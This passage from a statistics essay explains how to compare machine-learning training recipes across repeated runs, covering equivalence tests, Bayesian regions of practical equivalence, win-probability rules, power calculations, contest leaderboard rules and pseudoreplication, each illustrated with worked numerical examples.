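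For paired differences and a prior that favours no particular value, the posterior for Δ is a *t* distribution centred on the average difference, with the standard error as its scale. For B, the true gain has a 0.5% probability of being above 0.5 points, a negligible probability of being below −0.5, and a 99.5% probability of being inside the region. The Bayesian conclusion therefore matches that of the equivalence test, and the 0.5% equals the TOST p-value.

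In the mouse-visibility example, Williams also compared logistic regression with a small neural network. The p-value was 0.38 and the effect size was 0.066, which counts as "negligible". These results do not show that the two classifiers were equally good. The posterior probability that they were practically equivalent was only 66%, and there was a 33% probability that logistic regression was better by more than the region of practical equivalence allowed.

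The two approaches seem to conflict in another of Williams's examples, which compares a graph neural network (a model that works on networks of linked items) with a large language model on 11 pairs of languages. Bilingual speakers sometimes change language mid-sentence, and the models had to tell a genuine mixed sentence from a copy with the change moved elsewhere. Of the 1,000 Danish–English examples, only the graph network was right on 198 and only the language model was right on 159.

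McNemar's test compares two trained models on the same items, using only the items that exactly one of them got right. If the models were equally accurate, each should get about half of those items right. Here the p-value was 0.045, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The Bayesian version estimates the language model's share of the same 357 items. The posterior average for that share was about 0.45. Williams set the region of practical equivalence at 0.45 to 0.55, using the default width of 0.1 standard deviations either side of 0.5. This gave a 57% probability that the graph network was practically better and a 43% probability that the two were equivalent, so the comparison was undecided.

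Most of the gap between the two results comes from the margin, not from the Bayesian method being more careful. McNemar's test compared the difference between the models with zero, while the Bayesian analysis compared it with a region of differences small enough to ignore. That region was very wide. The models disagreed on 35.7% of the examples, so the edge of the region, a share of 0.45, corresponds to a lead of about 3.6 points of accuracy. The graph network's actual lead was 3.9 points. Elsewhere Williams suggests that 1 point might be a reasonable difference to ignore. With a region of ±1 point, the probability that the graph network is practically better rises from 57% to about 94%, just short of the 95% threshold.

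### Where the two approaches really disagree

Williams recommends the Bayesian approach because a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, the 0.05 threshold is only a convention, and with enough data a tiny effect will produce a small p-value.

The last objection is strong against tests of zero, but it doesn't apply to tests against a margin. If B's true gain is 0.3 points, more runs will push the p-value for "B gains more than 0.5" towards 1. The point about convention is fair, but it applies equally to the 95% threshold for the posterior, as Williams acknowledges by allowing 90% or 99% instead.

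The Bayesian approach has an advantage in what its numbers mean. For the undecided result on 10,000 test items, the equivalence test gives no further information, while the posterior gives a 21% probability that B's gain is above 0.5 points. A developer who has to choose today can use that probability. It suggests keeping A, and also that collecting more test items might be worthwhile.

The drawback of the Bayesian approach is that it requires a prior, and the choice can change the result. Suppose the true gains of the developer's past candidates were spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Using that distribution as the prior shrinks the estimated gain on 10,000 items from 0.30 points to about 0.12, and the probability that B is worth adopting falls from 21% to under 1%. If the record of past candidates is reliable, the smaller estimate is much better than one that ignores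 the record. But a sceptic can reasonably ask where the prior came from and whether the developer would have picked a different one if they had liked B.

Knopov and Shvai distinguish their equivalence test from the Bayesian approach because it limits how often researchers wrongly declare equivalence and comes with a formula for the number of runs. To check the error rate, they trained one small network 1,000 times, then repeatedly drew two groups of runs, shifted one group's scores by exactly the margin, and ran the test. It wrongly declared equivalence at most 5.5% of the time, against a target of 5%. Limiting this error rate matters most to someone who reads many such claims, such as a journal editor, and wants to know how many to expect to be wrong.

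For one paired comparison with no prior information, the two approaches almost always agree. They can differ because the equivalence test allows up to 5% beyond each end of the margin, while the Bayesian rule allows 5% in total. With 4% beyond each end, the equivalence test would pass, but the posterior probability inside the region would be 92%, below the 95% that the Bayesian rule requires. In practice, the choice of margin matters much more than the choice of approach, as the Danish–English example shows.

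### Winning three runs out of four

Bouthillier and colleagues take a different route and avoid choosing a margin in points. They estimate the probability that the new method beats the old one in a single pair of runs, and call the improvement meaningful if this probability is high enough. They suggest 75%. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train both methods in pairs and record the share of pairs that the new method wins.
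2. Resample the pairs with replacement many times, record the share each time, and take the range that holds the middle 95%.
3. Accept the new method if the lower end of that range is above 50% and the upper end is above 75%.

The third step is more lenient than it looks because only the upper end of the interval has to exceed 75%. The researcher shows that the new method wins more than half the time, but only that the data don't rule out a 75% win rate. With the recommended 29 pairs, 20 wins (69%) are enough. A test of superiority by a margin would require the lower end to exceed 75%.

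A simulation compared how often three rules for accepting a method make mistakes. A false positive means accepting a method that is no better, and a false negative means failing to accept one that truly wins at least 75% of the time.

| Rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each | About 10% | About 75% |
| Require an average gain of about two standard deviations, over 50 runs | Under 5% | About 90% |
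| Require a 75% chance of winning | About 5% | About 30% |

The rule that uses averages looks terrible, but the comparison is not quite fair to it. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the runs are independent, then the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of σ√2. A method with an average gain of g therefore wins a single comparison with probability

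P(win) = Φ(g/(σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this to 0.75 gives g = 0.67 × √2 × σ, or about 0.95σ. The rule based on averages required a gain of 1.9952σ, which corresponds to winning 92% of the time. It missed most of the meaningful improvements because its bar was twice as high as the definition of "meaningful". Averaging over 50 runs is a perfectly good way to estimate a gain.

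Like Cohen's *d*, a threshold of 0.95σ measures a gain in units of noise, which have no fixed relation to value. Here is the gain that the rule would require on the three BERT tasks, using the standard deviations that Knopov and Shvai measured across 25 runs:

| Task | Standard deviation between runs | Gain needed to win 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.21 points | 0.20 points |
| SST-2 | 0.49 points | 0.47 points |
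| RTE | 6.1 points | 5.8 points |

An extra point of accuracy is unlikely to matter nearly 30 times as much on MNLI as on RTE. The required gain also depends on how the developer runs the experiment. In the running example, A's and B's scores each have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so B would need a gain of 0.40 points if the runs were unpaired. With pairing, the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.16 points, so a gain of 0.11 points is enough, although B's true gain is the same in both cases.

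B won all eight pairs, so it easily passes the 75% rule. Even with only eight pairs, the exact 95% interval for its chance of winning still starts at 63%. But adopting B would lose the company $0.0002 per request.

The rule can also accept a method with no average gain. For example, if B wins by 0.3 points in 95% of runs and loses by 5.7 points in the other 5%, its average gain is zero.

The rule, like the default region of ±0.1*s*, suits the many researchers who can't put a price on an error, but a company that can has no reason to use the rule. The probability of winning is also useful to someone who will train each method once and wants to know which is likely to do better. Bouthillier and colleagues chose 75% because it separated noise from published improvements in their five case studies, and they say that research communities should set their own thresholds.

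### Contest rules with a margin and with a fixed target

Two public contests in training language models apply these ideas in their rules. Both judge a model by how well it predicts unseen text and state their thresholds in nats, a unit of prediction error. A reduction of 0.005 nats means the model gives the correct next piece of text about 0.5% more probability, on average.

In 2026 OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best language model in ten minutes on eight processors, with the code and model together limited to 16 megabytes. Models were scored in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text, but a new record had to beat the old one by the equivalent of at least 0.005 nats. Entrants had to submit enough runs to show that gain at p < 0.01. This is a test of superiority by a margin, because the null hypothesis is a gain of 0.005 nats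 or less.

The average gain therefore has to be a little larger than the 0.005 margin. Suppose an entrant submits ten runs that beat the record by an average of 0.006 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.0014, and the record counts as a fixed number. The standard error is 0.00044. Testing the gain against zero gives *t* = 13.6, which is overwhelming evidence of an improvement, but testing it against the margin gives *t* = 2.3 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.03, so the entry fails. With the same noise and number of runs, the average gain would have to be about 0.0063 nats to pass.

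The organisers probably chose the 0.005-nat threshold to keep trivial changes off the leaderboard, rather than deriving it from the consequences of an error. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 submissions in eight weeks, and many were small changes to entries already at the top. OpenAI also reran every entry on the record leaderboard itself. Entrants who only made the code faster, without changing the machine learning, did not have to supply the statistical evidence.

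The NanoGPT speedrun instead fixes the quality and has entrants compete on time. The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) require entrants to train a model on eight processors to a loss of 3.28 or less, and to submit enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that their average loss meets the target. An earlier reproduction of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took 45 minutes to train to the same loss. By early 2025 the record was about three minutes.

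A fixed target makes the statistics simpler, because the only noise is in the new entry's own runs and the old record's loss doesn't matter. An entry from May 2026, described in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), shows how easy it is to mix up beating the target with beating the old record. A small change to the model lowered its loss, which let the entrants cut 30 training steps. The old recipe missed the target with the same cut. Ten runs of the new entry had an average loss of 3.27865 (standard deviation 0.00105), and ten runs of the old record averaged 3.27941 (standard deviation 0.00145).

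The write-up puts a p-value of 0.0014 beside the 0.00076-nat improvement over the old record. But that p-value fits the comparison with the target:

t = (3.28 − 3.27865)/(0.00105/√10) = 4.1

Compared with the old record, *t* is only 1.3 and the p-value is about 0.2, so there is little evidence that the new recipe reaches a lower loss. It doesn't need to, because the contest only requires a loss of 3.28 or less, and the new recipe reaches that sooner.

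One speedrun entry cut training time from 80.40 to 79.85 seconds on the entrants' own machine. With ten runs of each version, the difference is highly reliable (*t* is about 7.6), but it is only 0.7% of the total. The speedrun's rules in early 2025 fixed a target loss in advance but set no minimum speedup, so any reliable gain in time counted.

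## How many training runs are needed

Eight pairs of runs were enough to show that B's 0.30-point gain is reliable but too small to justify the switch. Two unpaired runs of each model would have shown almost nothing. Before training anything, the developer can predict both outcomes from the noise between runs, the size of the true gain and the desired power. Power is the probability that a test supports a conclusion when that conclusion is true. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of missing a real effect.

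### Detecting a difference

Suppose the developer trains each model n times, with no pairing, and a single model's score has a standard deviation of σ between runs. The average gain then has a standard error of

SE = σ√(2/n)

A two-sided test at the 5% level finds a difference when the measured gain is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured gain varies around the true gain Δ, and 80% of the time it lands above Δ − 0.84 SE. The test therefore has 80% power when Δ − 0.84 SE equals 1.96 SE. Substituting for SE and solving for n gives

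n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/Δ²

A's and B's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. To detect a true gain of 0.3 points, the developer needs 28 runs of each model (27.9 rounded up), or 56 in all. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs, because Δ is squared in the formula. Raising the power to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and increases the number of runs needed per model from 28 to 38.

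Planning for a gain of 0.3 points makes sense for someone who wants to know whether B's recipe has any effect. A developer who cares only about gains that cover B's extra cost loses nothing by missing smaller ones, so they can plan for the 0.5-point margin instead, which takes about 10 runs of each model.

Pairing lowers the count because it removes the luck that A and B share. If the per-pair differences have a standard deviation of σ_d, the standard error is σ_d/√n, and the formula for the number of pairs is

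n = σ_d²(1.96 + 0.84)²/Δ²

With the 0.16 points measured in the example, this gives 2.2 pairs, but three pairs are too few because the t-test's multiplier is then 4.30 instead of 1.96. The actual power is about 43% with three pairs, 71% with four and 88% with five. So the developer needs five pairs, or ten runs instead of 56.

The standard correction replaces both normal multipliers with values from the t distribution. Those values depend on n, so the developer raises n step by step until the two sides of the formula agree. With dozens of runs, the correction hardly changes the required number (the unpaired count goes from 28 to 29), but with a handful it can double it. A developer who also wants to use the sign-flip test as a check needs at least six pairs.

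The saving depends entirely on the correlation of 0.93 between A's and B's scores, which arises because the two runs in each pair share training data. If they shared only a seed number and the correlation were zero, σ_d would be 0.57 and the developer would again need about 28 pairs.

### Showing equivalence

To pass an equivalence test, the measured difference has to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside both edges of ±δ. If the models are truly identical, the experiment can fail at either edge. An 80% chance of success then leaves 10% for each, which corresponds to 1.28 standard errors. This is the formula that Knopov and Shvai derive:

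n = 2σ²(1.645 + 1.28)²/δ²

For σ = 0.4 and δ = 0.5 it gives 11 runs of each model.

The assumption that the models are identical is the most favourable one possible. If B's true gain is 0.3 points, only 0.2 points separate it from the margin, and nearly every failure happens at that edge. The formula becomes

n = 2σ²(1.645 + 0.84)²/(δ − Δ)²

and the count rises to 50.

| Aim | True gain | Unpaired runs per model | With the t correction | Pairs, if differences vary by 0.16 |
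|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a difference from zero | 0.3 | 28 | 29 | 5 |
| Show equivalence within 0.5 | 0 | 11 | 12 | 3 |
| Show equivalence within 0.5 | 0.3 | 50 | 51 | 6 |

Knopov and Shvai found the formula unreliable below five runs and advise rounding any smaller answer up to five.

Each of these counts depends on the distance between the true gain and the value the test has to reject. The formula for the last row also applies to a test of whether B's gain exceeds the margin. If the true gain is 0.8 points, 0.3 points above the margin, the developer needs 22 unpaired runs of each model. As the true gain approaches the margin, the count grows without limit. With a true gain of 0.45 points, 0.05 points below the margin, an unpaired experiment would need 792 runs of each model.

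The comparisons that need the most runs are those where a wrong choice costs least. If B's gain is 0.45 points and the break-even point is 0.5, adopting B loses $0.00005 per request, or $5,000 over 100 million requests. Unless the runs are very cheap, the developer should stop adding runs and pick either model.

The number of runs needed depends as much on the noise between runs as on the distance to the margin. Knopov and Shvai calculated how many runs per method it would take to show equivalence within 1 point of accuracy if the methods were identical. For BERT, trained with the same recipe on each benchmark, it would take 3 runs on MNLI (which their rule raises to 5), 5 on SST-2 and 636 on RTE. Even a 5-point margin would take 27 runs on RTE. Showing equivalence within 1 point is therefore impractical on RTE, and a paper that reports such a tie from a few seeds has probably just failed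 to find a difference.

These counts use the spread of scores on one fixed test set. Including test-item noise in the calculation would raise the SST-2 count from 5 to 20 for no benefit, since extra runs do not reduce that noise.

### An experiment that two runs could not settle

The experiment that prompted Knopov and Shvai's work had two runs per method, a margin of 0.01 in AUROC and a standard deviation of about 0.008 between runs. The standard error of the difference is then also about 0.008, and the t multiplier for a 90% interval is 2.92. The interval would therefore typically extend about 0.023 on each side of the measured difference, more than twice the margin. It could fit inside ±0.01 only if the runs of each method agreed unusually closely.

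In a simulation with that much noise, comparisons with two runs per method showed equivalence about 3% of the time, even when the methods were identical. The published study's design therefore made a failure to show equivalence almost certain.

If the methods were identical, 12 runs per method would have given 80% power. The running example also needs 12, because its noise is likewise 0.8 times its margin. If the true difference were the 0.0056 that the experiment measured, 12 runs per method would give only 36% power, and reaching 80% would take about 42. For identical methods, loosening the margin to 0.02 would reduce the number needed for 80% power to about five, and tightening it to 0.005 would raise it to 45.

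The same thing happens with real runs as with simulated ones. Knopov and Shvai took the two image-classifier comparisons that had shown equivalence with ten pairs and tested every smaller subset of those pairs. They found equivalence in 2–4% of the subsets of two pairs, 3–7% of the subsets of three and 7–9% of the subsets of five.

With so little power, passing an equivalence test is also almost no evidence that the methods are equivalent. The test can pass up to 5% of the time when the methods differ by exactly the margin, and it might pass only 3% of the time when they are identical.

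### Estimating the noise with a pilot

All of these formulas need σ, which the developer usually doesn't know but can estimate from a pilot by training each model a few times. Knopov and Shvai suggest four to six pilot runs per method. They tested this on a public collection of 1,000 runs of one small image classifier. They drew a pilot of five runs for each of two hypothetical methods, calculated the number of runs needed for 80% power, drew that many new runs and applied the equivalence test. They repeated this 5,000 times at each of two margins.

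| | Margin of 1.73 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per method actually needed | 12 | 33 |
| Median count from the pilot | 9 | 24 |
| Power achieved | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Power achieved using an upper bound on the noise | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average total runs, using the pilot estimate | 34 | 77 |
| Average total runs, using the upper bound | 50 | 121 |

About two-thirds of the pilots gave too low a number of runs. One cause is that a variance estimated from a few runs falls below the true value more often than above it, even when scores are normally distributed. The other is that this classifier occasionally trains badly, and 60% of ten-run pilots contain none of the worst 5% of runs. The first cause matters more, since power still reached only 0.72 and 0.69 when the simulation used normally distributed scores.

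The fix is to use a noise estimate that the true noise probably doesn't exceed. Knopov and Shvai used the one-sided 80% upper confidence bound on the variance. With five pilot runs per method, this multiplies the estimated variance, and so the number of runs needed, by about 1.7. Using the bound brought the power close to the target with roughly 50% more runs. This is a rule of thumb, because the bound covered the true variance in only 61% of pilots on this collection.

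For paired runs the multiplier is larger, because five pairs give only four degrees of freedom. If a pilot of five pairs of A and B gave a standard deviation of 0.16, its upper bound would be 0.25, and detecting a gain of 0.3 points would take eight pairs instead of five. The developer should leave the pilot runs out of the final test, because reusing them makes the number of runs depend on the scores, which can distort the error rate.

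### Models that a developer can train only once

Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran the same calculation after discovering how much their Greek-reasoning model varied. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points and 90% power, they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. Both counts exceeded their budget. The counts are also rough, because the standard deviation was estimated from only three runs and its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

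Pretraining a language model costs far more than fine-tuning one. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) uses three seeds for models of up to 3.1 billion weights and notes that repeated runs are uncommon at this scale. The largest repeated-run study that van der Wal and colleagues list is by Madaan and colleagues, who trained a model with about 7 billion weights ten times.

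With one run of each model, the developer cannot estimate σ, the standard deviation between runs, and has to get it from another source. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of σ√2, so it is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds 1.96σ√2, or about 2.8σ.

A few recent projects measured σ for language models. *DataDecide* (2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 training-data mixtures, 14 scales and three seeds, and found standard deviations of up to 2 points of accuracy at 1 billion weights. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether models do better if they train on artificial strings before ordinary text, with one run for most settings and three for one model of 3 billion weights. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) ran three seeds of a new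 design with 131 million weights. *SPICE* (2026) trains each model once and takes its noise estimate from a study by Cagnasso and colleagues of models with 134 million weights.

| Where the noise estimate comes from | Measure | σ | Gap that two single runs must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monea and colleagues, 131 million weights | Loss | About 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Cagnasso and colleagues, 134 million weights | Loss | Up to 0.011 | 0.03 |
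| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, 3 billion weights | Average accuracy | 0.25 points | 0.7 points |
| *DataDecide*, 1 billion weights | Accuracy | Up to 2 points | 5.5 points |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 36 billion weights, fine-tuning only | Accuracy | 4.4 points | 12 points |

The estimates for accuracy differ by a factor of 17, so a value borrowed from a different model or benchmark may be badly wrong. Even the lowest estimate is large enough to cast doubt on many published claims. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu compares designs with 1.3 billion weights, finds swings of 2–4% from randomness alone, and attributes many reported gains of about 2% to it.

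*SPICE* defends single runs by arguing that the compute is better used for tuning hyperparameters. That is reasonable, since repeating a badly tuned baseline only measures the wrong comparison more precisely. Its reporting is harder to defend, because it follows Cagnasso and colleagues in giving losses to two decimal places, which will lead readers to treat a gap of 0.01 as meaningful. With Cagnasso and colleagues' upper figure for the noise, a gap between two single runs would have to reach about 0.03 to stand out.

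If retraining A takes little compute and retraining B takes a lot, the developer can repeat A alone. Ten runs of A give a usable estimate of σ, and a single run of B has to beat A's average by about 2.4σ, which is 0.95 points in the running example. The method assumes that B is no noisier than A, which the developer can't check from one run of B.

#### Resampling the test items

Bootstrapping the test items while keeping the same two trained models takes the least compute. The resulting interval describes how the gain might change with different questions but not with different training runs.

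Knopov and Shvai measured the effect of this omission in simulations. When run-to-run noise was large (a standard deviation of 0.01 in AUROC), the nominal 95% interval contained the true difference between the methods only about 53% of the time. Adding runs didn't help, because the interval became narrower but still didn't account for the noise between runs. Resampling runs and items together gave 84% coverage with two runs per method and 94–95% with five to eight.

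Others argue that variation between seeds is the wrong measure. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, objects that repeating a run on a fixed set of questions misses the noise that comes from the choice of questions. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, one model's scores varied by less than 0.5 points across three evaluation seeds. For the same reason, the benchmark's documentation warns against using that figure to judge whether two models differ.

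Wang also ran significance tests over the questions on pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. The tests gave more significant differences than expected by chance on one question-answering benchmark and fewer on another, HellaSwag. Wang concludes that seed variation is an intuitive standard but not the statistical one.

This is right for choosing between two finished models. But the excess of significant results on the first benchmark is a reason for caution when comparing recipes, because it means that two runs of one recipe can produce models that really differ, as Reimers and Gurevych found.

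Variance between training runs can be larger or smaller than the noise from sampling test questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found training variance roughly twice as large on their benchmark of 1,000 questions, where the usual error bar for sampling questions is ±3.4 points. Sampling noise can be larger when the training recipe is stable and the test set is small. A claim about recipes therefore needs to account for both, and a paper that gives one error bar should make clear which noise it covers.

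A developer comparing two finished models can still make an item-level test much more sensitive. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and Wang calculates that two models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analysis ignores that they answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem lowers that to 8 points, and averaging several answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, two training runs from the same starting point differed by 1.7 standard errors when scored once and by 3.5 after averaging over five successive saved versions of each model. Each model's five versions come from a single training run, so averaging them doesn't replace training with new seeds.

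#### Repeating runs at a smaller scale

Monea and colleagues trained their new design and a standard one once at each of five sizes, from 53 million to 1.7 billion weights. The new design had the lower loss at every size, by 0.042 to 0.068. They then repeated the second-smallest size with three seeds and half the training data, and the gap was 0.050 (p = 0.0004).

At the largest size the gap was 0.068, so σ would have to be about 0.024 there, eight or nine times its value at the small size, for luck to plausibly explain the gap. That is unlikely, particularly because the gap grows steadily with size. The evidence is weaker against a rival design that adds the same extra computation without separating the two roles of the network's internal state. Its loss was only about 0.02 higher, and if noise were two or three times the small-scale value, a gap of that size would be hard to distinguish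 from luck in any single comparison. However, the gap appeared at all five sizes.

The same three seeds also supported a claim that two of the rival designs were equivalent to within ±0.01 (p = 0.003). Three runs were enough because the noise was about 0.3 times the margin, compared with 0.8 times in Knopov and Shvai's detection experiment. However, the margin seems to have been chosen after the results were known, since the equivalence test came after the observation that the two losses were close.

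Training small models can fail to reveal problems that appear only in larger ones. Of the fifty runs by van der Wal and colleagues, the two outliers were both at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their loss during training. None of the forty runs at the four smaller sizes had this problem. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, one of three seeds diverged for one method at 1.3 billion weights. A developer who estimates σ from small models should treat it as a lower limit for larger ones.

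Allen-Zhu takes a different approach to small-scale experiments, replacing ordinary text with artificial tasks that each require one skill, such as following a chain of references several steps long, so that even small models show clear differences between designs. A design that does better on these tasks might not do better on real text. Allen-Zhu reports that preliminary results from models with 1 to 8 billion weights agree closely with the small-scale findings. This is helpful but modest evidence, because the results are preliminary and come from the inventor of the tasks.

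Where possible, it is better to repeat one comparison at the scale that matters. In the study of artificial strings, ordinary pretraining at 3 billion weights scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 with three seeds, and training first on interleaved brackets added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The 95% interval for the average gain is about 1.5 to 2.1, which is narrow for three pairs. On a separate grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed. The repeats therefore support the average gain but undermine any claim about grammar, and single runs could not have shown this difference. The repeated setting had the largest gain at that size, so the smaller gains in other settings may not be as reliable.

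*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), which studies how much language models gain from seeing the same text several times, uses both approaches. Its main comparisons have three or six pairs. Its broad sweeps mostly have one run per setting, so it treats any difference below 0.002 bits per byte in them as unresolved. For one comparison between two model sizes, it accepts practical equivalence only if the whole interval lies within ±0.005. Any project that relies on single runs could set a threshold like this without using extra compute.

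#### Repeating only the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often takes little enough compute to repeat, even when pretraining does not. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, give a good reason to repeat it. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on its own solutions to mathematics problems, keeping either the solutions with the correct answer or those that agreed with the majority of the model's attempts. For each method, they counted how many problems the model lost the ability to solve for every one it gained.

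| Selection | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Majority vote | 0.55 | 1.53 | 1.33 |

The majority vote appeared to do less damage with the first seed, but with the next two, it made the model lose more than it learned. Although pooling the two new seeds would have given a p-value of 0.0076 in the opposite direction, Xu and colleagues don't rely on this result because pooling treats problems from two training runs as if they came from one.

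They recommend at least three seeds and a power calculation beforehand. Three seeds are enough to reveal an unstable method, but with three runs per method, an unpaired test reaches 80% power only when the difference is about three standard deviations. Three seeds are easily enough to settle a comparison like one in the same project, where learning from a stronger model's solutions raised accuracy on competition problems by 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points, while the majority vote changed it by 3.3, −1.5 and 0.7.

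Repeating the fine-tuning is enough to answer the developer's question if A and B start from the same published model and the company will keep using that model. It isn't enough if the methods differ in how they pretrain. Knopov and Shvai attribute 38% of the variance between BERT runs on SST-2 to the pretraining seed, and the total standard deviation is about 0.5 points. With one pretrained model per method, the standard error of the difference therefore cannot fall below about 0.43 points, however many times the developer repeats the fine-tuning. The developer could not distinguish a half-point gain from a chance difference between the two pretraining seeds.

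#### Making a narrower claim

If none of this is feasible, researchers can honestly claim only that this particular trained B beats this particular trained A. Supporting that claim requires one run of each and an item-level test.

A few runs can also limit how large an effect could be, even when they cannot establish that it exists. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, a stricter constraint on the weights raised the loss with some seeds and lowered it with others. With three seeds, the intervals still ruled out an improvement larger than 0.0049 at one training budget and 0.0003 at a longer one. These limits are more useful for deciding whether to adopt the constraint than a report of "no significant difference".

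Another option is to measure something less noisy. The three runs by Kirouane and Petrocheilos that varied so much in accuracy all reasoned almost entirely in Greek, which the original model never did, and their typical reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words long. Three seeds are plenty to show a change from never to nearly always. This approach works only if users care about the stable measure, and here they did, because Greek readers could not check reasoning written in English.

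The one accuracy effect that survived in their project came from comparing 15 separately trained models that differed in several ways, rather than repeating a single recipe. The second phase of training had a 6.9-point effect (p = 0.0008). Each model provided evidence about that phase while also testing something else, so a project that already planned to train 15 variants needed no extra runs for repeats. This design has to vary the factor of interest independently of the others, so it must be planned before the first run.

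## Ways a false improvement passes the test

The paired t-test gave B's gain a p-value of 0.001, which assumes that the eight differences are independent and that nobody chose the runs, the settings or when to stop based on the scores. When one of these assumptions fails, a recipe that is no better than the old one can pass the same test, and adding runs often makes the false improvement look more convincing.

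### Counting answers as training runs

Suppose the developer trains A and B five times each and asks every model the same 200 questions. That gives 1,000 pairs of answers. Testing them as 1,000 independent results is an error that Krishnamachari calls pseudoreplication. Five models from one recipe tend to get the same questions right, so their answers to one question provide much less information than answers to five questions.

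Say B leads by 3 points on average and the two models disagree on a tenth of the 1,000 pairs. In the five pairs of runs, B leads by 1.5, 3.0, 5.0, 2.5 and 3.0 points. B's advantage on a question, averaged over the five pairs, has a variance of 0.068 from question to question. Three analyses of these data give different answers:

| What the test treats as one observation | Observations | Standard error (points) | p | Claim it supports |
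|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of answers | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.003 | None |
| One question, averaged over seeds | 200 | 1.8 | 0.10 | These trained models would differ on new questions |
| One pair of runs, averaged over questions | 5 | 0.6 | 0.006 | New training runs would differ on these questions |

B's recipe reliably wins on these 200 questions, but 200 questions are too few to show that it would win on others. A claim about new runs and new questions has to account for the variation in both. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), which trains models on long recordings of people's daily lives, does this with a bootstrap that redraws both the participants and the training seeds each time.

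In *InPars-Light*, a study of models that rank search results, Boytsov, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained each model with three seeds, averaged each query's score over the seeds, and ran a paired t-test across the queries. An extra stage of training made their largest model significantly worse. They then found that one of its three runs had failed to converge. The test correctly showed that these three runs were worse on average, but thousands of queries cannot show whether such failures happen in one run in three or one in thirty.

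The same mistake can come from counting one run twice. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) compares two settings of a penalty over 90 pairs of scores, but these include two readings of each trained run, and the paper estimates that they overstate the independent evidence about tenfold. The difference is significant with the 90 pairs but not in the paper's main analysis, although its average size is the same in both. The paper includes the 90-pair result only as a warning. Knopov and Shvai avoided a similar mistake with the BERT collection, which has 125 fine-tuned models from only 25 pre-trained ones, by using one fine-tuned model per pre-trained model in their equivalence tests.

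A paper may have treated answers from the same run as independent samples if its sample size equals the number of questions times the number of seeds, or if it reports a tiny p-value from three runs. Krishnamachari fixes this by reducing each run to one number and testing those numbers.

### Splits that share data

Repeated splits of one dataset give correlated results because they share examples. If each split uses 80% of the data for training, any two training sets have about 80% of their examples in common. A plain t-test on the per-split differences estimates the standard error of their average as s/√K, where s is their standard deviation and K is the number of splits. This estimate is too small because the formula treats the differences as independent, and because s doesn't include the luck that all the splits share.

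By the earlier formula for correlated runs, the average has variance σ²[1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K], where σ² is the variance of one difference and ρ the correlation between splits, but s² estimates only σ²(1 − ρ). Dividing the first by the second gives

Var(d̄) ≈ s²[1/K + ρ/(1 − ρ)]

Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2003 to approximate ρ by the share of the data held out for testing. Then ρ/(1 − ρ) equals n_test/n_train, the ratio of the two parts, and the corrected test statistic is

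t = d̄ / (s√(1/K + n_test/n_train))

Suppose ten 80/20 splits give an average gain of 0.6 points with a standard deviation of 0.8. The plain test has a standard error of 0.25, so *t* is 2.4 and *p* is 0.04. The corrected standard error is 0.8 × √(0.1 + 0.25) = 0.47, so *t* is 1.3 and *p* is 0.24. With 100 splits of the same data and the same average and spread, the plain *t* rises to 7.5. The corrected *t* rises only to 1.5, which is right because the extra splits add no new data.

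*Beyond Differences* (Fuchs and Kreiss, 2026) applies the correction to seeds. It compares methods that estimate how much an offer or a treatment changes each person's behaviour, with 30 seeds on each real dataset. Every seed splits the same people differently, so on most datasets the paper adds 0.25 to the 1/30 that multiplies the variance, which makes the standard error nearly three times as large. Where a dataset is so large that different seeds use mostly different people, it estimates a smaller correlation.

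The running example could have this problem too, because each seed picks A's and B's training examples. If the eight training samples came from one pool and any two shared a fifth of their examples, a cautious correction would set ρ to 0.2. The t statistic for B's gain would then fall from 5.3 to 3.1, and the p-value would rise from 0.001 to about 0.02.

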